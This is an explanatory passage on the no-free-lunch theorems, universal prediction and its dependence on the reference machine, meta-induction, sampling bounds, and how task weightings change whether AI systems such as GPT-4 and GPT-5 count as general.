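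A computer can approximate the predictor by running all programs in parallel and giving each n-bit program a 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, this approximation competes with every fast predictor that has a short program, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the program's length. For a 1,000-bit program, the slowdown is a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹.

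Sterkenburg argues that approximation cannot support the claim to universality. The approximate predictions eventually converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time, so anyone who needs a prediction must decide when to stop. If they use a computable rule to decide, the whole procedure is computable and fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule can determine when to stop, nobody can actually carry out the method. He concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

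This is a stronger objection to using the universal predictor as a method than to using it as a yardstick, because an unattainable ideal can still be a useful standard. However, nobody can calculate exactly how far a real system falls short of the universal predictor.

### Changing the reference machine

The same predictor can have a short program on one machine and a long one on another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the Kolmogorov complexities of x on machines U and V. If an interpreter that lets U run V's programs is c bits long, then

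K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

A similar inequality holds in the other direction, usually with a different constant. Neither constant depends on x.

Suppose each machine's interpreter for the other is 10,000 bits long. A string's complexity can then differ between the two machines by at most 10,000 bits. This is 1% of the length of a million-bit string, but 100 times the length of a 100-bit string. The effect on probabilities is even larger, because each extra bit in a program halves its weight.

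Sterkenburg points out that once we choose two machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as we observe longer sequences, but if we choose the machines after fixing a particular sequence, the difference can be as large as we like. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a universal prior can distribute its probability over sequences of any given length in any way. It can make them all equally likely, in which case the no-free-lunch theorems apply until the data exceed that length.

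The earlier example with 19 inputs and 19 labels shows what this means for a small problem. Inputs 4, 8 and 11 have labels 4, 8 and 11, and two of the functions that fit, with arithmetic modulo 19, are

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The function f₁ belongs to a small family, the 361 functions of the form ax + b. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that f₂ also belongs to a family of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A good fit from a small family is less likely to be a coincidence, but this applies equally to both functions, so it is no reason to prefer f₁. Only someone who already prefers f₁ would think the second family was contrived to fit the data.

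Program length breaks the tie once we choose a machine. Suppose f₁ takes 10 bits and f₂ takes 30. The prior then favours f₁ by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Both functions fit the three observations perfectly, so the data leave these odds unchanged. Suppose another machine has f₂ as a built-in operation, so that f₂ takes 10 bits. Its program for f₁ computes f₂(x) and subtracts (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), and takes 30 bits in total. The odds are now a million to one in favour of f₂, although the data are the same.

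The two functions differ on all 16 remaining inputs, so one more observation would decide between them. If f₁ is correct, a learner using the second machine loses about 20 bits on that observation and then recovers. That loss hardly matters over a million symbols, but here it is about a quarter of the roughly 81 bits needed to list all 19 labels.

### Simple functions that are hard to search

The universal prior is less helpful for search. Everitt and colleagues assign each function a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity given the possible points and values. They prove that this prior provides a free lunch when there are enough points.

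Some functions have the value 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however many points there are. But with a million points, at least one of these functions needs a program of about 19 bits or more, because there are too few shorter programs to describe them all. When the number of points is large enough, the prior must give some of these functions different probabilities. This violates Igel and Toussaint's condition for all search methods to tie, which requires functions that take the same values equally often to have the same probability. Everitt and colleagues also prove that methods differ in the expected number of evaluations they need to find the highest value.

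The free lunch is small, because this expected number still grows in proportion to the number of points, s. The proof uses a program that simulates a given computable search method on every possible function and outputs one on which the method finds the highest value last. This program needs little more than the method's own code, however large s is, so the prior gives its output at least some fixed probability c. The method therefore needs at least c × s evaluations on average. Since random search also takes a number of evaluations proportional to s, no computable method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

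This growth also occurs with uncomputable methods. If a function has a single 1 among s positions, and all positions are equally likely, every method needs (s + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find it. Everitt and colleagues show that the universal prior gives each of these functions at least a fixed fraction of its probability under that uniform prior, so the overall average grows in proportion to s.

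These results do not show that all search methods are about equally good in practice. For a method whose description is 100 bits long, c is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound guarantees even one evaluation only when there are about 10³⁰ points. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn against overstating their result, and note that methods may still differ substantially.

More importantly, the theorem implies that a short description can make a sequence easy to predict without making a function easy to search. If a function equals 1 at only one of a million points, it takes about 20 bits to specify that point but half a million evaluations on average to find it. The same prior can therefore favour learning in one kind of task and provide little help in another.

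### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence uses the universal prior to score agents, which take actions and receive rewards:

Υ(agent) = Σ weight(environment) × value(agent, environment).

The sum runs over all computable environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. The value is the agent's expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with less weight on rewards in the distant future. This is a generality score whose task distribution is the universal prior. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI achieves the maximum by definition if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine.

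Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the score depends entirely on the universal machine used to define the prior. Suppose AIXI's first action under the original prior is A, and some environment always gives zero reward to agents that begin with A and full reward to agents that begin differently. A new prior gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and multiplies all the original weights by 0.001. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has some weight. Under the new prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

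The change required is small, since adding about ten bits to a program divides its weight by 1,000. With a suitable machine, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score.

Experience corrects a bad prior in the example with 19 inputs, but Leike and Hutter show that this can fail when an agent chooses its own actions. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. An agent with this prior follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out whether a departure would really end its rewards. In a task with one point for each correctly predicted bit, such an agent could keep following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, although random guessing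 would get half.

The earlier exception for dominance, which needs no weights, does not apply here because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Comparing agents over every computable task therefore requires weights.

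A defender can reply that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a probability for each machine from how easily others can simulate it, but the equations had no solution. Another proposal is to require short interpreters between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. That requirement also allows a dogmatic prior for a simple policy, such as doing nothing, because the machine that produces this prior has short interpreters to and from the standard one.

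### Measuring length from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language. They propose measuring program length relative to all the information an observer already has, which they call the observer's information vantage point. For example, a program that prints *Hamlet* must contain the whole text if the computer has nothing else to work with, but it can be a short download command if the computer has internet access.

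In the formal version, the reference machine U has a read-only store q, which might hold the contents of a computer's disks and a snapshot of the web. A program can look up anything in q, but it has to include the location, so adding information to q doesn't always help. A library of every possible 410-page book would add nothing, because the location of a particular book would take about as much text to specify as the book contains.

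Let M^q be the universal prior for programs that can consult the store q. Access to q can greatly reduce the regret bound. A language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits to write out, so under the ordinary bound the universal predictor's loss can exceed the model's by roughly that much. If q contains the model, a 50-character command (400 bits) might retrieve it, which would reduce the bound for M^q to about 400 bits.

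The main theorem applies to any rival predictor, with code p, and any data x:

loss(M^q, x) − loss(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant.

Here MI^q(p : x) is the universal predictor's loss when given only q, minus its loss when given both q and p. It measures how much information the rival's code provides about the data beyond what q provides. The constant depends only on U.

So a rival can do much better than M^q only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. A program that lists the next 1,000 coin flips could outperform M^q by about 1,000 bits. A program that contains a billion random digits unrelated to the data gains no advantage from them, although the bound based on program length would allow an advantage of billions of bits.

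A second theorem shows that nobody can reliably create such information from nothing. If an r-bit program generates the rival's code using only q and random numbers, the expected value of MI^q(p : x) is at most about r bits. An engineer whose knowledge is all in q therefore can't write a short program that produces a much better predictor than M^q, except by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately.

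This gives a reason to prefer f₁ in the example with 19 inputs. It is easy to write a program that settles on f₁ after learning only that input 4 has label 4. In existing languages, a program could settle on f₂ that early only if its author had built in something equivalent to the other two observations.

### Whether a vantage point is a prior

Mathematically, the yardstick in this reply is relative to a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues state in an appendix that if q is finite, one can build it into the reference machine to get another machine, V, and that their method is then "just classical Solomonoff induction with respect to V". Sterkenburg presents a theorem that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture of predictors, so choosing a vantage point means choosing a prior.

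He also doubts that a preference for simplicity explains the universal predictor's success. Any prior can be rewritten as a code that gives more likely sequences shorter descriptions, so calling a sequence "simple" means only that the prior makes it likely. The derivation of the regret bound supports his doubt, because it assumes only that every rival has positive weight. A mixture that gave f₂ more weight than f₁ would satisfy a bound of the same form.

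Ebtekar and colleagues add a reason for using one prior rather than another. An observer cannot use information they lack, and has no reason to ignore what they have. The observer also doesn't need to settle on one language, because q can hold interpreters for several, and a program needs only a short pointer to the right one. This is a good answer to the worry about choosing the wrong machine for a long prediction task. It does not answer Leike and Hutter's result, because Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem is about prediction under log loss, not about agents that choose what they observe.

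Even observers who agree completely about the available information can get different predictions. Suppose they have seen a million 0s. If the universal predictor treats the 0s as the beginning of the sequence, it becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. If the 0s are in q and the predictor starts afresh, the probability that the next bit is 1 is at least some fixed amount, however many 0s there were. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the continuing predictor minimizes total loss over a lifetime, while the restarted one limits regret in each new episode. Choosing between them means deciding what should count as one task.

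The theorem also assumes unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. A vantage point does not measure the difference between a real system that finds a pattern in a second and one that needs a century, though the difference is obvious to users. Ebtekar and colleagues expect the ideal to be most useful when a system has far more computing power than its rivals, and they leave the trade-off between data and time to other work.

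A more important gap for claims of generality is that the theorem compares an ideal predictor with each rival separately and doesn't rank the rivals. To rank a system that predicts chess games better against one that predicts medical records better, we still need task weights. These could come from the tasks' description lengths, but the lengths depend on q. If a chess club's store includes software that shortens a chess task's description by 30 bits, that task gets about a billion times as much weight as it would without the software. A hospital with a large medical library but no such software could use the same rule and rank the two systems the other way round.

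## Whether past experience can show which task distribution we face

The chess club and the hospital could consult their records instead of calculating description lengths. If the weights in a generality score represent how often each task comes up, last year's tasks seem to be good evidence about them. Wolpert considered a similar proposal in 2020, in which someone records how well several search methods do on randomly chosen real problems, then trains a learner on those records to predict which method to use. But predicting the method is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it too.

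### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by reusing their counting argument. Suppose we will meet a series of N problems, each a function from n inputs to k labels, so that there are kⁿ possible problems. If we number the possible problems, the series is itself a function from positions to problem numbers. After m problems, there are k^((N−m)n) possible ways to continue the series, and each possible next problem comes first in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

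With two inputs and two labels, for example, there are four possible problems. Suppose we face ten in a row, and the first eight are the same. There are then 4² = 16 possibilities for the last two. Each of the four problems comes ninth in four of them, so counting alone gives no reason to expect the ninth problem to match the first eight.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that past experience cannot be the root justification for an inductive bias. They are responding to Goldblum and colleagues, who argued that real datasets and neural networks share a preference for simplicity. The evidence for that claim comes from past datasets, so it supports predictions about new datasets only if they resemble the past ones.

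Even if we assume that the future will resemble the past, we must decide in which respect. Suppose programming made up 10% of a company's tasks two years ago, 30% last year and 50% this year. Next year's share might be 30% (the average so far), 50% (the latest figure) or 70% (the trend), and each forecast assumes a different resemblance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) credits the philosopher Nelson Goodman with the point that induction cannot certify which respects matter. The paper argues that any procedure for choosing a framework is itself a choice of the same kind, which would include picking the forecasting rule that has worked best so far. It accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions about the functions involved, but argues that this regress remains.

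Like the original theorem, the result about series of problems counts every possibility equally, so it doesn't show that every possible next problem is equally likely. It also doesn't establish how much a learner must assume at the start for experience to become useful.

### A toy model of evolution

People often justify an inductive bias by its past success, and explain their own biases as products of evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask whether natural selection could produce a useful bias from nothing. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each genetically wired to compute some function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Each day they all receive the same input, and a creature survives only if its output equals that input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

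If every function is equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives each day, and one in 6,859 survives all three days. Every output for a new input is still equally common among the survivors, just as every output remains equally probable after a uniform prior is updated on the same three observations. The survivors are therefore no better at new tests than the original population was, and only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day.

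A small change in the starting population makes a large difference. The table compares the uniform population with two others. In the first, one creature in 1,000 computes f₁(x) = x, and in the second, one in 1,000 computes f₂, the cubic from the earlier example. The rest are as before. The two functions agree only on the first three inputs.

| Starting population | Survival rate on day four |
|---|---|
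| All functions equally common | 5.3% |
| One creature in 1,000 computes f₁ | 88% |
| One creature in 1,000 computes f₂ | 0.7% |

In the second population, the creatures that compute f₁ all survive the first three days while nearly all the others die, so by the fourth day they make up 87% of the population. In the third population, the creatures that compute f₂ become just as common and then all die. The three populations faced the same tests, so the difference on day four comes entirely from how they began.

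Ebtekar and colleagues think life began with something like the second population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute, including f₁, would have been more common than others from the start. This plausibly explains how living things acquired useful biases, but it doesn't prove that the biases will remain useful, since that also depends on the later tests.

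### Combining forecasters

In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2016) called the theorem a radicalized version of Hume's scepticism about induction. His own answer to Hume is meta-induction, which bases its predictions on those of other methods, giving more weight to methods with better track records. He argues that meta-induction shows one can do nearly as well as the best method available, whatever happens, but not that any method will predict well.

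Suppose N forecasters each predict a number between 0 and 1 in every round, and then everyone sees the outcome. The loss is the distance between forecast and outcome. Each forecaster has weight exp(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a small positive number, and the meta-inductive forecast is the weighted average of all the forecasts. After T rounds, with a suitable η, its regret against the best forecaster satisfies

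regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

The proof follows the total weight:

1. Every forecaster starts with weight 1, so the total is N.
2. In each round, the logarithm of the total falls by at least η times the loss of the averaged forecast, minus η²/8.
3. At the end, the total is at least the weight of the best forecaster, exp(−η × its loss).
4. Together, these facts imply that the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) gives the bound.

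With 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107 units of extra loss, which is about 1% per round. Over 100 rounds, it would be about 11% per round. With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 186 units, so having a hundred times as many forecasters less than doubles it. These figures assume that we know the number of rounds in advance. If we don't, we can use a version with a bound about two and a half times as large.

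The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. An adversary can choose them, and they need not follow any probability distribution. Unlike the regret bound for Solomonoff induction, this bound applies to a method that a computer can run, but it compares that method with far fewer rivals, only the N forecasters whose predictions we can use. Schurz calls these forecasters' methods accessible, a notion that Ebtekar and colleagues borrowed for their information vantage point.

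Averaging matters because copying the forecaster with the best record can fail badly. Suppose Anna and Ben always make opposite predictions of 0 or 1, and we copy Anna when their records are level. If Ben is right in the first round, we are wrong and switch to him. If Anna is right in the second, we are wrong again, and their records are level once more. If this pattern continues for 10,000 rounds, Anna and Ben are each right 5,000 times and we are never right. The weighted average stays close to 1/2 and loses about 5,029 units, only 29 more than either of them.

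This gives a reason to trust ordinary scientific prediction without the circularity Hume identified. Nobody can prove in advance that scientists will predict better than fortune-tellers. But if they have done so up to now, meta-induction gives their forecasts most of the weight, and the argument for using meta-induction doesn't rest on meta-induction's past success.

### Wolpert's reply and Schurz's answer

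Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. If we average uniformly over all possible outcomes, every way of combining the forecasters still has an expected loss of 1/2 in the next round. The regret bound describes a head-to-head distinction between methods, but he thinks this distinction gives no reason to prefer one under conventional Bayesian decision theory.

He also considers the guarantee weak for real science, because scientists rarely revise their theories after each new result and consider only a few theories at a time. His point about revision is a good one, since if we could change the weights only once every 100 rounds, the bound for 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds would rise from 107 units to 1,073. The small number of theories is less of a problem for the bound, which gets tighter as the number of forecasters falls, but the guarantee has little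 value if all the theories are poor.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that Wolpert's average assumes a uniform prior. Averaging over all priors instead of all outcomes only replaces a uniform prior over outcomes with a uniform prior over priors, as the proof of that theorem already suggested. Schurz also denies Wolpert's claim that he favours a prior that is uniform over the frequency of 1s, and says that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. In his view, Wolpert's evidence from statistical physics concerns objective probabilities, whereas a prior is a rational degree of belief.

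Schurz illustrates the move up a level with a single event that has probability p. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the expected probability of the event is 1/2. If the same p applies to every event in a series, two occurrences in a row have probability 1/3, not the 1/4 that a uniform prior over sequences would give, and after ten in a row the probability of another is 11/12. So even with no idea what p is, we can learn from experience if we assume that p stays the same.

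For the long run, Schurz argues that the uniform prior gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction dominates inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and intelligent prediction has a chance only on these, so he sees no reason to rule them out at the start. For the short run, he accepts that meta-induction has a small regret. He thinks this is acceptable because the method does well when events are regular and avoids heavy losses when they are not, and he cites computer simulations in which it does both.

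The tie between methods also depends on how we score forecasts. Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Someone who always forecasts 1/2 loses 1/4 every round, while someone who always forecasts 0 or 1 loses 1/2 on average. A cautious forecaster therefore does better even under a uniform prior. Schurz says squared loss increases the short-run advantages of meta-induction.

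Wolpert's example of anti-cross-validation shows that a perverse method can succeed where a sensible one fails. Schurz accepts this but replies that the example assumes the sensible method has no access to the perverse one's predictions. With access, the sensible method will do nearly as well as the perverse one wherever the perverse one is the best available. In the example with 10 forecasters, adding an eleventh raises the bound only from 107 units to about 109. However, a method that reverses every prediction of the new combination would still be outside the group, and in some worlds it would do far better than the combination.

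The guarantee therefore holds, but only relative to the methods in the group. Wolpert is right that we can't use it to judge how likely the next forecast is to be correct. But it is still useful in practice, because someone who has only these ten forecasters can be sure of doing not much worse than the best of them, whatever prior is right.

Meta-induction can help someone choose between AI systems in a similar way. Suppose a company has ten systems and can score all of them on each of 10,000 tasks as the tasks arrive. If it chooses a system at random for each task, with probabilities proportional to the weights, its expected total loss is at most about 107 units more than the best single system's, as long as the tasks don't depend on its random choices. If it learns only the score of the system it chose, the guarantee is weaker. Either way, the company has a good policy for using the systems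 without knowing which task distribution it faces.

### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone who uses machine learning needs a belief about the distribution of all possible problems. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all require the same one. An inference can rest on a local assumption, such as that two features of a house predict its price.

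Many standard learners work this way because they take two inputs, the data and a model. A Bayesian learner's model includes a prior chosen for the problem. Empirical risk minimization takes a set of candidate functions as its model and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Its expected error is at most √(ln F / 2n) above that of the best candidate, where F is the number of candidates and n the number of training examples. This bound holds for any source of data if the examples are independent draws from it. A learner that instead picks the candidate with the most errors gets correspondingly close to the worst one.

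This guarantee compares the learner only with other functions in its model. Take a larger version of the earlier example, with inputs and labels from 0 to 10,006, all inputs equally likely, and f₁(x) = x as the true function. One model contains all functions of the form ax + b, and another all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, with arithmetic modulo the prime 10,007. Each has about 100 million members, so with 1,000 examples, the learner's expected error is at most 9.6 percentage points above that of the best member of whichever model it uses. The first model contains f₁, so its best member makes no errors, but every member of the second is wrong on at least 99.97% of inputs, because a cubic equation modulo a prime has at most three solutions.

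Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the learner is justified in both cases, and that the user is to blame for the bad result in the second. The learner is generic, since it accepts any such model, but it isn't universal, because no model suits every problem. This removes the apparent conflict between the no-free-lunch theorems and the guarantees of learning theory, but the user still has to justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this can start an endless regress, in which each assumption rests on an earlier inference with assumptions of its own. They think the regress soon moves beyond machine learning and becomes Hume's original problem of induction.

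They also acknowledge that method and model are much harder to separate in deep learning. This makes it less clear how far their defence covers the systems people now call general. If someone asks a language model to continue a list of numbers without saying what kind of rule produced it, they supply only data. The bias must then come from the system itself, and the worst-case theorem applies to that system.

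### What a random sample can show

The result about series of problems lets the next problem be anything at all. Sampling avoids this by assuming that tasks come from a fixed source. Suppose someone specifies a task distribution, draws n tasks from it independently at random, and averages a system's scores on them, with each score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that this average differs from the true generality score by ε or more is at most

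2 × exp(−2nε²).

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 tasks, the average is within about 0.043 of the true score, with at least 95% confidence. With 100 tasks the margin is 0.136, and with 10,000 it is 0.014. If ten systems are tested on the same 1,000 tasks, all ten averages are within 0.055 of their true scores with the same confidence.

Estimating a system's average score from a random sample requires no prior over problems and no knowledge of the task weights, only a way to draw from the distribution. It works however many different tasks there are and whether or not they have anything in common. A hospital that picks 1,000 of last year's queries at random can estimate a system's average score on all of that year's queries without knowing what share concerned drug doses.

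It is harder to see how this is consistent with Wolpert's theorems. Suppose a system has a fixed answer to each of a million yes-or-no questions, and it answers 90% of a random 1,000 correctly. If every possible answer key is equally likely, the system's expected score on the questions outside the sample is still 50%, but the inequality gives a range of about 86% to 94% for its score on all million.

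The conflict disappears because such a sample would almost never occur under that prior. The system's true score on the million questions would almost certainly be within 0.002 of 1/2, and its chance of scoring 90% or more on the sample would be less than 1 in 10¹³⁸. The inequality holds for every answer key because it limits how often the procedure gives a misleading result. The probability that this particular result is misleading depends on a prior, so the inequality alone does not give it. Wolpert thinks this probability should guide our choices, since we know the data and not the truth, and he calls guarantees about how often a procedure misleads "backwards". But someone who concluded that the sample was misleading would have to be so certain in advance that the system was guessing that almost no evidence could change their mind.

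Wolpert also says that competitions with hidden test sets rely on an assumption that nobody has formalized. If the organizers draw the test tasks at random and the contestants cannot see them, the inequality justifies part of what people conclude from such competitions, namely how the systems perform on the pool of tasks the organizers drew from. It does not justify conclusions about tasks from elsewhere.

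Last year's queries are a sample of next year's only if nothing important changes. Suppose a system averages 0.90 on the hospital's sample, but a fifth of next year's queries are of a new kind and the rest are like last year's. Its score on the new kind could be anything from 0 to 1, so even if 0.90 were exactly right for the old kind, its overall score could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92. A larger sample of last year's queries would not narrow this range.

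The hospital can check for changes by drawing another 1,000 queries next year. If neither the system nor the distribution has changed, the two averages will differ by more than 0.061 at most 5% of the time. A larger difference is therefore good evidence of a change, but the hospital gets that evidence only after it has relied on the old score. A small difference is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the system might have improved while harder queries became more common.

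A sample also cannot show whether it came from the right population. If the hospital samples queries that staff typed into its existing software, it leaves out questions they had learned not to ask because the software handled them badly. If it instead sampled questions that patients asked their doctors, it would be estimating a different score. With enough data from either source, the hospital can make its estimate as precise as it likes, but those data will not show whether it should have used the other source.

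## How a verdict of "general" changes when tasks are reweighted

The hospital's choice of source matters more when the two scores are further apart. If a system averages 0.90 on the queries staff typed and 0.88 on the questions patients asked, the hospital can reach the same verdict with either source. If the second average is 0.40, the verdict depends on which source the hospital chooses. The no-free-lunch theorems don't specify the size of this difference, but simple arithmetic limits it, and published test results provide some real examples.

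### Games against everything else

Suppose system S scores 0.99 on games and 0.05 on everything else, while system L scores 0.50 on games and 0.80 on everything else. If games carry a share w of the weight, the generality scores are

S: 0.99w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.05 + 0.94w

L: 0.50w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.80 − 0.30w.

The two averages are equal when 1.24w = 0.75, or w ≈ 0.605, so S has the higher average only when games carry more than about 60% of the weight.

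| Weight on games | S | L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 0.770 |
| 50% | 0.520 | 0.650 |
| 60% | 0.614 | 0.620 |
| 70% | 0.708 | 0.590 |
| 90% | 0.896 | 0.530 |

The ranking depends on the weights, but people who choose different weights can still agree on it. Suppose everyone gives games between 5% and 50% of the total weight. L leads by 0.688 at 5% and by 0.13 at 50%, and because the lead changes linearly with the weight, L leads throughout the range. Anyone calling S more general would have to argue that games deserve more weight than all other tasks combined.

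Suppose we add a system M that scores 0.99 on games and 0.80 on everything else. M dominates both S and L, so no choice of w gives either of them a higher average. Conversely, one system dominates another if its average is at least as high under every distribution. Some distributions put all the weight on a single task, so it must do at least as well on each task.

Whether M dominates S depends on how finely we divide the tasks. M and S could have the same average on games even though S is better at Go and M is better at poker. If we listed Go as a separate task, M would no longer dominate S.

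### Average and breadth

The average alone can be misleading. When games carry 70% of the weight, S averages 0.708 and L only 0.590, yet S fails at nearly everything except games. Measuring breadth, the share of task weight on which a system reaches a stated threshold, shows this weakness. At a threshold of 0.50, S has a breadth of 70% and L has 100%.

Breadth can mislead too, because it ignores how far a system is above or below the threshold. If we raise the threshold to 0.51, L's breadth falls to 30% even though its performance hasn't changed. Someone who reports only breadth could make either system look broader by choosing the threshold. Reporting the average, the breadth and the threshold together makes this harder to hide.

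### How much a small shift can do

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully call a system an artificial general intelligence without specifying a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computation, memory and time. One of Majumdar's nine requirements for AGI is breadth, which means that the system must reach a performance threshold on tasks that carry all but a share δ of the total weight. Others include learning new tasks quickly, benefiting from earlier tasks and coping with small changes to a task.

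Majumdar proves that a system can meet the requirements under one distribution and fail them under another. The proof compares a distribution with all its weight on a task the system does well to one with all its weight on a task the system does badly. The proof is valid, but these distributions differ as much as any two can, so it doesn't establish that a realistic change in the weights would change the verdict.

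Majumdar also makes the stronger claim that "arbitrarily small perturbations of the task distribution" can destroy a system's status as an AGI. Majumdar measures a shift by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the weights that two distributions give to any one set of tasks. For example, raising the weight of games from 50% to 55% and reducing the weight of everything else proportionally is a shift of 0.05. To prove the claim, Majumdar moves a share η of the total weight to a task on which the system fails. The system then fails on tasks with at least η of the weight, which violates the breadth requirement if η is greater than δ.

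That condition prevents the shift from being arbitrarily small, since δ is a fixed positive number. Suppose the requirement tolerates failure on 5% of the weight and the system currently fails on 2%. A shift of size d can raise the weight of the failed tasks by at most d, so only a shift of more than 3 percentage points can make the system fall short. Arbitrarily small shifts are enough only if the system is exactly at the limit. The broader claim omits the condition on η that Majumdar's theorem includes.

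The paper's theorem on robustness has a similar problem. It concerns systems whose performance may fall by more than a fixed amount on at most a share δ of the tasks when somebody alters them. Majumdar concludes that a system violates this requirement if its performance falls by more than that amount on any positive share of the tasks. But the proof uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which holds only when δ is zero, meaning that no failures are allowed.

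The average is also stable under small shifts. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then for any two distributions μ and ν,

|average under μ − average under ν| ≤ total-variation distance between μ and ν.

To turn μ into ν, we move weight from some tasks to others, and the total weight moved equals the distance between μ and ν. Moving weight from one task to another changes a system's average by the weight moved times the difference between its scores on the two tasks, which is at most 1. For example, moving 5 percentage points of weight to games raises S's average by 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047 and lowers L's by 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. Since each average can change by at most the total weight moved, a system that leads by more than twice that amount stays ahead.

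A small shift in weights can still change the verdict if the system's score is close to the pass mark. Suppose a system must average at least 0.62 to count as general. L passes when games carry 60% of the weight and fails when they carry 61%, although its average falls by only 0.003.

A rule about the worst tasks can have the same effect. If a system must score at least 0.30 on every task that has any weight, S passes when games are the only task and fails if any other task has a weight of even one in a million. Majumdar proves that the lowest average a system can have under any distribution is its score on its worst task, which is 0.05 for S and 0.50 for L. This worst score is a standard that doesn't depend on the distribution, because a list of tasks is enough to calculate it, although the paper takes the proof to rule out any such standard. With a pass mark of 0.50, L passes under every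 weighting of these two tasks. Majumdar's better objection to this standard is that adding a single very hard task to the list can ruin any system's result.

The bound does not rule out large changes in score when the task weights shift greatly. Two tests with no tasks in common have a distance of 1, so a system could score 1 on one and 0 on the other.

### Ten domains with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human cognition into ten domains, based on a leading theory from psychological testing, and gives each domain 10% of the total score "to prioritize breadth". A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The table converts the paper's results for two older OpenAI models into percentages of the marks available in each domain.

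| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Total with equal weights | 27 | 57 |

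At this level of detail, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and ties in the other three. Anyone who accepts the ten domains and their scores must therefore rank GPT-5 at least as high as GPT-4, whatever weights they use.

GPT-5's total depends much more on the weights than its ranking above GPT-4 does. With all the weight on memory storage, its total would be 0%, and with all the weight on mathematics, 100%. Few people would defend either choice, but even if each domain must have between half and twice its original weight, GPT-5's total can range from 41% to 75.5%, and GPT-4's from 13.5% to 42.5%. These ranges overlap slightly only because GPT-5's lowest total and GPT-4's highest come from different weightings. Under any single weighting within these limits, GPT-5 leads by at least 15.5 points.

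The same results can also be measured by breadth, the share of domains in which a system reaches a given threshold. GPT-5 reaches 40% in eight of the ten domains, 50% in five and 90% in three. GPT-4 reaches these thresholds in four, two and none. A system that scored 57% in every domain would also have a total of 57%, but its breadth would be 100% at the 50% threshold and zero at the 90% threshold.

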